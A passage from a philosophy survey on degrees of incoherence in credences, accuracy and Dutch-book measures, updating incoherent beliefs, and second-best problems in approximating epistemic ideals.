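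Most later work measures incoherence with a number. The bookmaker's sure profit is a poor measure by itself because it depends on how much he bets. With tickets that return 100 instead of 1, the person with 0.6 and 0.6 loses 20 instead of 0.20, but she is no more incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets and take the highest rate of loss that any combination of bets can produce.

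One can measure the size of a bet by its stake (the amount a winning ticket returns), by the most the incoherent person can lose, or by the most the bookmaker can lose. For several bets, one can add the sizes together or use only the largest. This gives six measures, which produce six different results for the same person.

| Size of each bet | Sure loss divided by the total | Sure loss divided by the largest |
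|---|---|---|
| The stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most she can lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the bookmaker can lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The differences between the six measures matter because they don't all rank people in the same order. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a contradiction, and so pays 0.10 for a worthless ticket. She is certain to lose the 0.10, which is also the most she can lose, so dividing her certain loss by her greatest possible loss gives a rate of 100%. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the contradiction also has a rate of 100%, although he is much further from the correct credence of 0. Dividing by the stake instead gives 0.1 and 0.9, which is more sensible.

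Dividing by the total stake causes a different problem. Suppose a second person has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about the election and makes the same mistake about the weather. She seems more incoherent than someone who makes it only once. But a bookmaker who exploits both mistakes doubles his total stake as well as his profit, so his rate stays at 0.10. If he divides by the largest stake instead, the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, choose the largest-stake measure for both reasons. They point out that if the total is used, a credence of 0 in a logical truth fixes a person's degree of incoherence, whatever her other credences are.

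Schervish and colleagues used their measures to examine the habits of statisticians. Many researchers use tests that would wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, regardless of how good their data are. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, the hypothesis is that it is 0, and all mistakes are equally serious. With fairly precise data, choosing a 5% test over a 10% test prevents 5 false alarms in every hundred cases where the hypothesis is true, but misses about 13 more discoveries in every hundred where it is false. This choice is worthwhile only if the hypothesis is at least 72% likely. With data half as precise, choosing the 5% test over a 1% test is worthwhile only if the hypothesis is at most 70% likely.

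A statistician who makes both choices about the same hypothesis is in effect buying at 72 and selling at 70. A bookmaker could profit from this, but he would gain only about 2.4% of the money she puts at risk, and even the most profitable pair of trades of this kind would bring him only about 8%. If we only called the habit incoherent, we would not distinguish it from being certain of a contradiction.

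One can also measure incoherence without any bets, by finding the coherent credences nearest to the person's own. If c stands for her credences, her degree of incoherence is

I(c) = min d(c, y), for all coherent y,

where y is a set of credences in the same propositions and d is a measure of distance. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, one of the nearest coherent pairs is 0.5 and 0.5. Adding up the differences gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which mathematicians call the Manhattan distance. Adding up the squares of the differences gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

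The Manhattan distance of 0.2 equals the sure loss divided by the largest stake. De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved that this always holds for unconditional credences. If no stake is larger than 1, the most a bookmaker can be sure of winning equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent credences.

### A path that always improves accuracy

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes and then amends Staffel's strategy for showing that it is better to be less incoherent. Staffel first finds something valuable that full coherence secures and incoherence rules out, such as accuracy or safety from Dutch books. She then shows that people can have more or less of it, and looks for a measure of distance on which moving closer to coherence brings more of it.

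De Bona and Staffel proved the main result about accuracy in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017). Like the accuracy argument for coherence, their result requires a measure of inaccuracy that is continuous and strictly proper. The measure must also be additive, meaning that the total inaccuracy is the sum of the scores for each credence, and convex, meaning that a credence halfway between two others never scores worse than the average of their scores. The Brier score meets all these conditions.

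Let c be a person's incoherent credences and c\* the nearest coherent ones. If she moves a fraction λ of the way from c to c\* in a straight line, her new credences are

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λc\*, where 0 < λ ≤ 1.

According to Proposition 1, c_λ is less incoherent than c and more accurate however the world turns out. The measure of inaccuracy determines the distance used to find the nearest coherent credences. The distance between c and coherent credences y is the amount by which someone with credences y would expect c to be less accurate than y. For the Brier score, this is the sum of the squared differences between the credences in c and y.

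The first three rows of the table show the person's credences along this path. The last two show other coherent credences she might have adopted.

| Credences in A and not-A | Squared distance from coherence | Sure loss, stakes up to 1 | Inaccuracy if A is true | Inaccuracy if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
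| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.805 | 0.005 |

A drawing shows why the theorem holds for the Brier score. Each pair of credences is a point in a square, with the credence in A measured along the bottom and the credence in not-A up the side. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. The bottom right corner, (1, 0), represents the truth if A is true, and the top left corner, (0, 1), represents the truth if A is false. A person's inaccuracy is the squared distance from her point to the corner that represents the truth.

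The person at (0.6, 0.6) is closest to the diagonal at its middle, (0.5, 0.5), and the line from her position to the middle meets the diagonal at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end is her squared distance from the middle, 0.02, plus the squared distance from the middle to that end, 0.50. Moving to the middle therefore reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.02, whichever end is the truth. With more propositions, the coherent credences form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the possible states of the world. The angle at the nearest point may then be wider than a right angle, which makes the gain larger.

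Convexity guarantees that moving half the distance to the nearest coherent credences brings at least half the gain in accuracy. In this case it brings three quarters, since inaccuracy falls by 0.015 out of a possible 0.02. Convexity is also the most disputed of the conditions. The spherical score, a well-known alternative to the Brier score, is strictly proper but not convex. Under a score like that, moving all the way to the nearest coherent credences still guarantees a gain, but the theorem does not cover moving only part of the way.

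In 2018 De Bona and Staffel showed that a single path can improve accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books at the same time. In the table, the sure loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to zero, while inaccuracy also falls. Moving in a straight line towards any coherent credences reduces the sure loss. Suppose the person moves halfway towards some coherent credences. The average of those credences and the coherent ones nearest to her old position is also coherent, and it is half as far from her new position as the nearest ones were from her old one. To be certain of improving accuracy as well, she has to choose her direction more carefully.

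### Closer to coherence but further from the truth

Suppose the person with 0.6 and 0.6 decides her credence in A was the mistake and lowers it to 0.4. She is now coherent, but if A is true, her inaccuracy has risen from 0.52 to 0.72. No smaller change, measured by Manhattan distance, would have made her coherent, since every coherent pair from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.2 away from her original credences. A person who thought only about sure losses would have no reason to prefer the middle of that range to its ends.

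Someone with credences of 0.05 and 0.95 is also coherent, but if A is true, his inaccuracy is 1.805, more than three times her original inaccuracy. So a lower degree of incoherence does not make one person more accurate than another. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* accepts this. It aims to show that valuing accuracy and valuing coherence are compatible, and states that they are not equivalent.

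This leaves a problem for the approximation thesis. Proposition 1 compares a person only with people further along the straight path from her credences to the nearest coherent ones. But we usually want to compare people whose opinions have little to do with each other. Suppose Ruth has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 and her neighbour has 0.2 and 0.7. He is closer to coherence, since his squared distance from it is 0.005 and hers is 0.02. But if A is true, his inaccuracy is 1.13 and hers is only 0.52. Neither dominates the other, and Proposition 1 does not apply.

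A tighter connection between incoherence and accuracy does cover this case. Ruth's squared distance from coherence, 0.02, was exactly the amount of inaccuracy she was certain to remove by moving to (0.5, 0.5), and no other move guarantees more. Someone who holds 0.5 and 0.5 expects her own credences to be the most accurate, so she expects no alternative to beat Ruth's by more than 0.02 on average. An improvement that averages no more than 0.02 cannot exceed 0.02 in every case. The argument works for every measure of inaccuracy that is continuous, additive and strictly proper, whether or not it is convex. A person's degree of incoherence is therefore the largest improvement in accuracy she could guarantee by changing her credences.

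The approximation thesis would then follow from Graded Accuracy Dominance, the principle that a person who misses out on less guaranteed accuracy is, in some sense, in a better epistemic position than one who misses out on more. If this principle is true, every difference in degree of incoherence matters, including the one between Ruth and her neighbour. If it is false, some of these differences don't matter, at least for someone who thinks that accuracy is the only thing that makes a credence good.

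The best support for the principle is an analogy with waste. Suppose one shopper throws away a receipt worth a guaranteed refund of 90 pounds, and another throws away one worth a guaranteed refund of 1 pound. The second shopper may still end the year poorer for other reasons. Most people would nevertheless say that the first made the worse mistake, because she threw away more money that she could have had whatever else happened. Incoherence is the same kind of waste, and one can discover it by comparing a person's opinions with each other, without knowing anything about the world.

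This makes the principle plausible as a claim about one fault, but being less incoherent is a weak reason to trust someone more. Ruth's waste is 0.02, and even the most incoherent credences possible for a proposition and its negation, 1 and 1 or 0 and 0, have a waste of only 0.5. The inaccuracy of coherent people in the table runs from 0.005 to 1.805. Accuracy depends much more on whether people have good evidence and have read it correctly.

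The ranking also depends on how one measures inaccuracy. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to whatever turned out to be true, so near certainty in a falsehood gets a very bad score. Suppose one person has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 in a proposition and its negation, and another has 0.01 and 0.9. By the Brier score, their degrees of incoherence are 0.02 and about 0.004, so the first person is about five times as incoherent. By the logarithmic score, they are about 0.041 and 0.050, so the second person is more incoherent. Both scores meet the usual conditions for credences strictly between 0 and 1, so which person is less incoherent remains unsettled until someone argues for one score over the other.

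### Losing no money and choosing well

Konek thinks that Staffel's account of accuracy is broadly right but that she has chosen the wrong practical value. Opinions are useful because they lead people to good choices, and being safe from Dutch books is a poor guide to whether they do. A conspiracy theorist and a first-rate forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe, although the forecaster makes much better decisions.

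In his main example, taken from earlier work by several philosophers, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in each, and moving towards them would certainly make him more accurate and less open to sure loss. But since he knows the chances, the obvious repair is to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

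Suppose Joshua must choose between two options. The cautious one is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the bold one is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the real chances, the cautious option is worth 3.8 on average and the bold one 4.6. The bold option is better for anyone whose credence in heads is below one third. Joshua's is, so it leads him to the bold option, though his credence in tails alone would lead him to the cautious one. Moving both credences to 0.5 would protect him from a certain loss of money, but either credence would then lead him to the cautious option, which is the worse choice.

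The comparison is just as clear if he moves only halfway. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent credences gives him 0.35 and 0.35, while moving halfway to the known chances gives him 0.2 and 0.5. A bookmaker could make the same sure profit from either pair, but given the known chances, the expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.545 for the first and 0.41 for the second.

Konek proposes replacing sure loss with a measure of how well credences guide action. The measure is a weighted average, over all possible choices between two options, of how far the option one would choose using those credences falls short of the better one. Under weak assumptions about the weights, the measure is strictly proper, like the standard measures of inaccuracy. So for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are certain to guide action better on average.

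To recover Staffel's conclusion, Konek needs a single change that is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance. He proves that one exists for credences in a proposition and its negation if the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, in a sense he defines exactly. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and spherical scores, but those two are not similar enough to each other. If someone has credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, and measures accuracy by the spherical score and guidance by the logarithmic score, no small step towards coherence is certain to improve both.

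Konek does not properly defend the assumption that the two measures must be similar, and he points out that Staffel's reliance on convexity is also open to dispute. His weights also need an explanation. They might represent how likely a person is to face each kind of choice, or how much she cares about choosing well in it. The second reading is a problem because, if Joshua is about to face the choices he cares least about, it would be wishful thinking to pick his credences for how well they perform in the others.

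The amendment improves the theory, since people want their opinions to lead to good choices and rarely meet a bookmaker who knows all those opinions. But it doesn't refute Staffel, because she recommends moving towards the nearest coherent credences only to people who have no information that favours another repair, and Joshua has plenty. Her theory is in any case meant to grade thinkers rather than advise them. Joshua's case shows that making an incoherent opinion coherent by the smallest change may not be the best response to it. How he should respond when coherence and fit with the evidence conflict is part of the general problem of conflicts between ideals.

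### Learning from an incoherent start

All these comparisons concern a person's opinions at one moment. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that they become unreliable once people start to learn. He disputes the claim that we can use degrees of incoherence to judge who is more rational from the point of view of accuracy, though he finds the Dutch book argument compelling.

Babic begins with the idea that we do not blame people's reasoning for bad luck. If someone in Seattle in November carefully arrives at a 70% chance of rain and the next day is dry, her forecast was inaccurate but not irrational. He turns this idea into a requirement called comparative consistency. If one person is less incoherent than another before an experiment, and both update their opinions diligently, the first should not end up more incoherent than the second, whatever the result.

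His counterexample involves two people, here called Anna and Ben, who are unsure of a coin's chance of landing tails, θ, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each person's opinion is a curve over this range, and their credence that θ lies between two values is the area under the curve between them. For a coherent person, the total area is 1. Anna's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which rises so steeply near θ = 1 that its total area is infinite. Ben's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has a total area of π. Ben is incoherent, but dividing his curve by π would make him coherent, whereas Anna's curve would still have infinite area after division by any number.

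They toss the coin once. Babic has them update by multiplying each curve by the probability of the result (θ for tails, 1 − θ for heads) without rescaling the curves afterwards. The total areas are then as follows.

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Ben | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

If the coin lands tails, Anna is still far more incoherent than Ben, but if it lands heads, she is perfectly coherent and he is not. They have done nothing differently in the two cases, so which of them is judged more rational depends on the coin. Babic adds that the same can happen after any number of tosses if they all land the same way, although this becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows.

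Babic gives two replies to the natural objection that Ben should have rescaled his curve. First, rescaling would erase the incoherence that the theory is supposed to measure, because everyone whose curve had a finite area would become coherent, however incoherent they were before. Second, a rule that people must become coherent before they learn would exclude Anna and many of the starting points that statisticians use, which often have infinite area and still lead to sensible conclusions once the data are in.

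De Bona and Staffel's *Updating Incoherent Credences* keeps the aim of limiting incoherence and uses it to find a better way of updating, whereas Babic keeps a standard way of updating and concludes that degrees of incoherence are misleading.

They build on Staffel's idea about forming new opinions. Ruth can't repair all her beliefs before she considers a new question, but she can avoid becoming more incoherent. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and then considers a differently worded sentence that is logically equivalent to A. The coherent credences nearest to hers, by Manhattan distance, assign A any value from 0.4 to 0.6, so a credence in that range for the new sentence leaves her degree of incoherence at 0.2. A credence of 0.7 would raise it to 0.3. Staffel showed that there is always some credence she can adopt in a new sentence without increasing her incoherence.

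De Bona and Staffel extend this to plans for learning. In their example, Jane and Clara both have credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.1, which is the women's degree of incoherence. Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5 if she learns that B is true, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Jane's plan seems more faithful to what they both believe, since they initially treated A and not-A as equally likely if B is true.

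A bookmaker who knows someone's plan can place some bets with her now and others after she learns the news. De Bona and Staffel calculate the most he can be sure of winning from her present credences and her plan together, with stakes of at most 1, and subtract the most he could be sure of winning from her present credences alone. The difference, which they call plan incoherence, is the sure loss that the plan adds. It is 0 for Jane and 0.13 for Clara. Any planned credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9 would add no sure loss. A plan with no plan incoherence satisfies what they call tolerant conditionalisation, which for a coherent person is ordinary conditionalisation.

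An incoherent person can therefore be more incoherent if she obeys another of the ideal's rules than if she breaks it. Suppose Jane's credence in not-B were 0.2 instead of 0.1. Her credence in A given B should be 4/9 according to the usual formula, which divides 0.4 by 0.9. Her degree of incoherence is about 0.144 if she follows the formula, but only 0.1 if she has a credence of 0.5 instead.

The same paper also has an example that undermines Babic's way of updating, though it doesn't mention the coin. A coherent person has credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", and 0.8 in B. On learning B, she should move to 0.5 in A. Suppose she plans to keep 0.4, the value she gets without rescaling. Before she learns whether B is true, a bookmaker sells her one ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if A and B are both true, and another for 0.08 that pays 0.40 if B is false. If B is false, she has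 spent 0.48 and gets back 0.40, so she loses 0.08. If B is true, he buys a ticket on A from her for 0.40, which cancels her first ticket, and she again loses 0.08.

So updating without rescaling is a fault in itself, and it can make coherent people incoherent. Someone who starts out thinking every value of θ equally likely has a total area of 1, and after a single toss this rule leaves her with one half. Babic recognises that the rule harms coherent people too, and replies that they are free to rescale. But since the rule can make a coherent person incoherent in one step, it is not surprising that it also changes the ranking of people who were already incoherent. Under tolerant conditionalisation, anyone who carries out her plan ends up coherent whichever way the coin lands, so luck cannot reverse the ranking.

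However, De Bona and Staffel's results cover only credences between 0 and 1 in a finite list of sentences. They don't cover a curve like Anna's, which is infinitely far from every coherent one, so Babic's point about the starting points that statisticians use still stands. His other point also stands in part. If everyone who learns in the best way ends up coherent, it makes no difference in the end how incoherent they were at the start. De Bona and Staffel can answer that few people will learn in the best way, and that plan incoherence ranks the plans of those who don't.

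They offer tolerant conditionalisation as a standard for judging plans, not as a rule that everyone must follow or advice that people could apply directly. Someone who discovers that she misread a table should correct that mistake, even if a different, smaller change would make her coherent. Finding the nearest coherent credences also requires the kind of calculation that becomes impossible when there are many opinions. An observer can use the standard to compare plans when the problem is small enough, but Ruth could not use it to manage all her opinions.

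Luck can also reverse the ranking of people who do nothing as odd as leaving their credences unscaled. Suppose Ruth's opinions about the election are coherent on the supposition that there will be no recession, but on the supposition that there will be one, she gives the government 0.6 to win and 0.6 not to win. Her neighbour's opinions are coherent on the supposition that there will be a recession, but on the supposition that there won't be one, he gives 0.55 and 0.55. He is less incoherent than Ruth. If no recession comes and they each adopt the credences they had on that supposition, Ruth will be coherent and he won't be.

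This breaks Babic's requirement, but it is hard to see anything wrong with the judgements. The news has made Ruth's mistake irrelevant, but not her neighbour's. A degree of incoherence describes somebody's opinions at one time, and luck can change those opinions. Babic's argument is a stronger objection to the further claim that the number measures how rational the person is. To measure that, it would be better to look at the person's plans for every possible result than at the credences she happens to end up with.

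## When does imitating the ideal make things worse?

An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a new book. Nobody is better qualified, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review on time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will ask someone less expert, who will do a decent job. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who introduced this example in 1986, concluded that he ought to decline.

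Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. A perfectly diligent professor would accept and write the review, which is worth 10. The real professor can imitate him by accepting, but if he then doesn't write the review, the result is worth 0. Declining is worth 6 because someone else will write it. He should therefore accept only if the chance that he will finish is above 60%.

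Philosophers call Jackson and Pargetter's view actualism, because they judge an option by what the person would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists judge it by the best the person could do, so they think the professor ought to accept, and that actualists let him use his laziness as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* has a similar case about a wedding invitation. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter add that the answer depends on which options we compare. If the options are whole plans, "accept and write" is the best. If they are just accepting and declining, declining is better. Whichever view of the professor's duty is right, an editor who knew him would hope that he declined.

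Beliefs can raise the same problem. De Bona and Staffel proved that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, but a person may be able to correct only some of their credences and not others.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have a general theorem about such cases. Perfectly competitive markets would produce an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Real markets are never perfectly competitive, and in 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that making each one as competitive as possible may not be the best policy. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) emphasises that their proof applies to maximising anything.

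The proof concerns at least three quantities x₁, …, xₙ, an aim F(x₁, …, xₙ) to maximise, and a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 on the combinations that are possible. At the best combination, every quantity xᵢ meets the condition

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ,

where Fᵢ is the rate at which F rises as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ is the rate at which the increase uses up the limit. For a shopper, this means that if a little more banana adds twice as much to her welfare as a little more cherry, it must also cost twice as much. Otherwise she could gain by swapping some of one for the other.

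Now suppose something prevents one of these conditions from holding, so that

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k ≠ 1.

Lipsey and Lancaster proved that even when the other conditions can still be met, the best attainable combination will usually break them too. Each of the other equations needs a correction on its right-hand side that depends on how the quantities interact, and this correction makes a difference except in special cases.

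The problem arises when the best amount of one thing depends on how much there is of others. In Daoust's everyday examples, a car and petrol are useful only together, a second car is worth little to someone whose first car works, and driving and drinking are each enjoyable but disastrous in combination.

He adds that second-best problems disappear if F and G are both sums in which each quantity has its own separate term. This is too strong, because separate terms preserve the ideal balance only between quantities that the new constraint doesn't involve. Suppose a student has an hour to revise four subjects, and her marks in each rise with the square root of the time she spends on it. Ideally she would spend 15 minutes on each. If her school makes her spend four times as long on history as on French, her best plan is about 22.7 minutes on history, 5.7 on French, and 15.8 each on maths and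 physics. Maths and physics still get equal time, as in the ideal plan, but maths and history don't, even though she could have given them 18.5 minutes each.

The theorem is surprising because it covers cases in which small changes have small effects. Wiens imagines a patient who should take an ounce each of two medicines that strengthen each other. Her doctor assures her that more of either is always better, up to an ounce. In some problems with this smooth structure, the available option nearest the ideal is not the best one, though a patient who couldn't take the full dose would naturally conclude that it was.

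### Four ways to approximate an ideal

Whether imitating the ideal fails depends on what "approximating" means, and Daoust distinguishes four senses. One can try to bring the relevant quantities close to their ideal amounts, get as much of the ideal's value as possible, share as many of its features as possible, or preserve as many of the relationships between its parts as possible.

The view that we should approximate an ideal by copying its features is the easiest to refute. In Daoust's example, your ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100 people, but nobody is coming to the actual one. Baking for 100 would copy a feature of the ideal, but the cake would be wasted. If you instead preserve the relationship of one slice per guest, you bake no cake, which is the sensible choice.

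Getting closer to an ideal in quantity can make things worse, because an option between the starting point and the ideal may be worse than both. Amartya Sen pointed out that someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. Getting closer in value is never a mistake, but only because it amounts to doing as well as you can.

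This leaves relationships, the kind of approximation that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem concerns. In Daoust's main example, a person's welfare depends on amounts of apples (a), bananas (b) and cherries (c). It equals ab + bc + ca, and the possible baskets satisfy

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

Bananas and cherries play the same role in both formulas, and the ideal basket has equal amounts of them. Daoust then adds a constraint that doubles the right-hand side of the ideal condition for apples and cherries (k = 2). The person could still meet the ideal condition for bananas and cherries by choosing equal amounts, but she does better with unequal amounts.

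| Basket | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Best under the new constraint | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |
| Best that also keeps bananas and cherries equal | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |

The best basket under the constraint has about one and a half times as many cherries as bananas. It is further from the ideal than the basket in the bottom row (0.38 compared with 0.33), so judging baskets by how close their quantities are to the ideal is a mistake here too. But breaking the ideal condition improves her welfare by only about 1%. Working out how large the gain is requires the actual functions, not just the theorem.

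### Credences and research communities

Daoust chose his functions carefully to avoid a problem with an earlier example of Wiens's. Wiens describes an ideal society that balances freedom, equality and security. He supposes that the ideal ratio of freedom to security can't be achieved, and shows that the best remaining society also lacks the ideal ratio of freedom to equality. But in his example both conditions reduce to the same equation, so ruling out one automatically rules out the other, and Daoust notes that no theorem is needed to explain this.

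The model is harder to apply to Bayesian norms than to fruit. Bayesians usually treat coherence as all or nothing, while the theorem requires quantities that vary continuously. They also tend to assume that ideal reasoners face no limits, which leaves nothing for G to represent. Daoust therefore borrows Staffel's idea that people can be closer to or further from satisfying each norm.

His thinker has credence a in A, b in B and c in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. Two norms apply to her. Probabilism requires b and c to add up to 1. The Principal Principle requires credences to match known chances, so ab should be 0.5. With equal weight on the two norms, her total departure from them is

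F = (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)².

Daoust then supposes that some feature of her psychology, perhaps a reluctance to hold strong opinions about many things at once, restricts her to credences for which ab + bc + ca = 1. She can still be ideal, with credences of 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352, which make F equal to 0. Finally, he adds a constraint that prevents her from meeting one of the two conditions for the optimum. The lowest possible value of F is then about 0.0198, with credences of 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, and these violate the other condition too.

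This example has a problem similar to Wiens's. No credences between 0 and 1 satisfy both constraints and the remaining condition, so the thinker could never have met that condition. It is also hard to imagine a mental limitation that these equations would describe. Daoust accepts that the most familiar limits, such as how many inferences a person can make, don't fit the model, because it restricts combinations of credences and not the work of reaching them.

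Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* gives a much simpler example. Someone has evidence that P has a chance of 0.5, but she is stuck with a credence of 0.6 in it. She can still choose her credence in not-P. Coherence requires 0.4, but her evidence supports 0.5. Her expected inaccuracy, by the Brier score, is 0.52 if she chooses 0.4 and 0.51 if she chooses 0.5, so she should expect to be more accurate if she is incoherent. But a bookmaker could then take 0.10 from her for certain by selling her a ticket on P for 0.6 and a ticket on not-P for 0.5, since only one of them would pay 1. An ideal reasoner would never have to choose between accuracy and avoiding such a loss.

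Daoust's other application is to the division of labour in science. It starts from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who considered two incompatible theories with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If all N scientists follow the evidence and work on the likelier theory, nobody pursues the other. Kitcher proposed choosing the number n who use method X, with the rest using method Y, to maximise

Pr(X succeeds, given n) + Pr(Y succeeds, given N − n) − Pr(both succeed).

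Suppose ten scientists can each work on one of two theories. Only work on a true theory can succeed, and each scientist who works on a true theory halves the chance of failure. If all ten work on the likelier theory, their chance of success is 51%. If they split evenly, it is 97%. Kitcher concluded that the community might be better off if some of its members were less clear-headed about the evidence. But scientists who judge the evidence perfectly can still agree that some of them will work on the less likely theory, so the example does not show that a community needs people with worse beliefs.

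Daoust adds more variables. A research community benefits when its members use diverse methods, rely on each other's results and criticise each other. A funding agency with a limited budget might have to choose between a new method, a conference and an expensive test of an existing theory. Diversity, reliance and criticism also affect one another. People can't criticise work they haven't read, they find more mistakes when they approach a problem from different directions, and they find it harder to rely on colleagues whose methods differ from their own.

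Suppose that everyone in a field trained in the same department, and the agency cannot change this. It could still divide its money between conferences and critical tests in the ideal proportion. But criticism is less productive among people who think alike, so some other proportion is probably better. Nobody knows exactly how these factors interact, so Daoust can conclude only that keeping the ideal proportion might be a mistake. This is still his more convincing application, because the limit on resources is real and the interactions are familiar.

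### Forming new opinions, and ideals that conflict

A thinker who can't repair her old opinions still has to form new ones. In *Should I pretend I'm perfect?*, Staffel (2017) extends Bayesian models of ideal agents to ask whether imperfect people should form new opinions the way ideal agents do. Philosophers already knew that ideal rules for action can be disastrous for imperfect people. Staffel finds the same problem with belief, where ideal rules for forming credences do not always produce the best results for people whose credences start out incoherent.

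Suppose a forecaster is sure that tomorrow will bring exactly one of rain, snow and dry weather, but her credences in them are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. She now needs one for "rain or snow". An ideal reasoner could add the credences in rain and snow, or subtract the credence in dry weather from 1, and get the same answer. The forecaster gets 1 by adding and 0.7 by subtracting. Before she considers the question, her squared distance from coherence is 0.03. Adding raises it to 0.054 and subtracting to 0.036. A credence of 0.8, which neither method produces, would leave it at 0.03.

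Ideals may also conflict with each other. Suppose a logician proves a theorem and then learns that someone gave her a drug that makes most people's proofs go wrong. Logical omniscience requires her to be certain of the theorem, but respecting the evidence about her own reliability seems to require less confidence, perhaps 0.9. Christensen has argued that coherence, responsiveness to evidence, and harmony between people's beliefs and their opinions of those beliefs can all conflict. If so, no ideal counterpart satisfies every requirement.

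Staffel's answer in *Unsettled Thoughts*, which Daoust summarises, is a piecemeal strategy. One imagines a separate counterpart for each requirement, measures the distance to each, and weights the distances by the importance of the requirements. With squared distances and equal weights, the logician should have a credence of 0.95. If logical omniscience matters three times as much, she should have 0.975. Each credence minimises the total weighted distance from the ideals but satisfies neither requirement. Someone who wanted to meet as many requirements as possible would pick 0.9 or 1 instead.

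The method gives definite answers only after someone has chosen the weights and the measure of distance. With absolute distances and equal weights, every credence from 0.9 to 1 does equally well. It is hard to see where the weights would come from. We can't get them from the ideal counterparts, because each counterpart satisfies just one of the requirements.

### Making up for one's mistakes

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo distinguishes norms of perfection, which are rules for being perfect, from norms of compensation, which are rules by which imperfect people allow for their faults, for example by rechecking a restaurant bill. He argues that some ways of being imperfect are better than others, and that the better ones needn't resemble perfection.

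DiPaolo uses this distinction to settle a dispute about disagreement. Suppose two jurors study the same evidence, and one becomes confident that the defendant is guilty and the other that he is innocent. On the Right Reasons view, a juror who has assessed the evidence correctly should not change her mind. Conciliationists think both should become less confident. If each juror gets 80% of cases right, and their mistakes are independent, then each has only a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. DiPaolo thinks perfection requires standing firm, but fallible people should compensate for their fallibility by becoming less confident.

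Schwarz is inclined to agree, but doubts that DiPaolo has correctly identified when compensation is appropriate. DiPaolo's test is whether a person is liable to break the ideal norms. But some people break them only because they don't try, and arguably they should start trying rather than compensate. Possibilists make the same complaint about Professor Procrastinate. It is also unclear whether what matters is the actual risk of a mistake or the person's reasons to suspect one. A person may have strong evidence of a mistake she could not have made, or be unreliable without any reason to think so. Schwarz suggests that people should perhaps compensate when they have no way of complying that would leave them sure of success. For example, someone may be able to divide the bill correctly but not be sure that he will.

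One of DiPaolo's examples shows how easy it is to confuse imperfection with ignorance. A doctor has two drugs, one of which would cure her patient and one of which would kill him, and she doesn't know which is which. DiPaolo thinks that ideally she should give the cure, but that because she is fallible she should give neither. Schwarz replies that giving neither may be the best option given what she knows. An ideal reasoner with the same information would also give neither. The doctor's problem is a lack of information, so we can learn little from the example about compensating for bad reasoning.

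### The missing counterpart

People who compensate for their mistakes create a problem for the approximation thesis itself. Suppose someone makes the usual mistake about Linda and then reads Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of it. She becomes less sure of her answers to probability questions and starts asking friends who are better at them. A defender of the thesis would judge how rational her new attitudes are by comparing them with those of her ideal counterpart.

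An agent's ideal counterpart needs to know the same things as the agent. If you have seen that a coin landed tails, it would be a mistake to compare your credence in heads with that of an ideal reasoner who hasn't looked. But the woman in the example knows that she is not ideally rational. An ideal counterpart couldn't know this about herself, because it would be false. Daoust concludes that the woman has no ideal counterpart, so there is no distance to measure.

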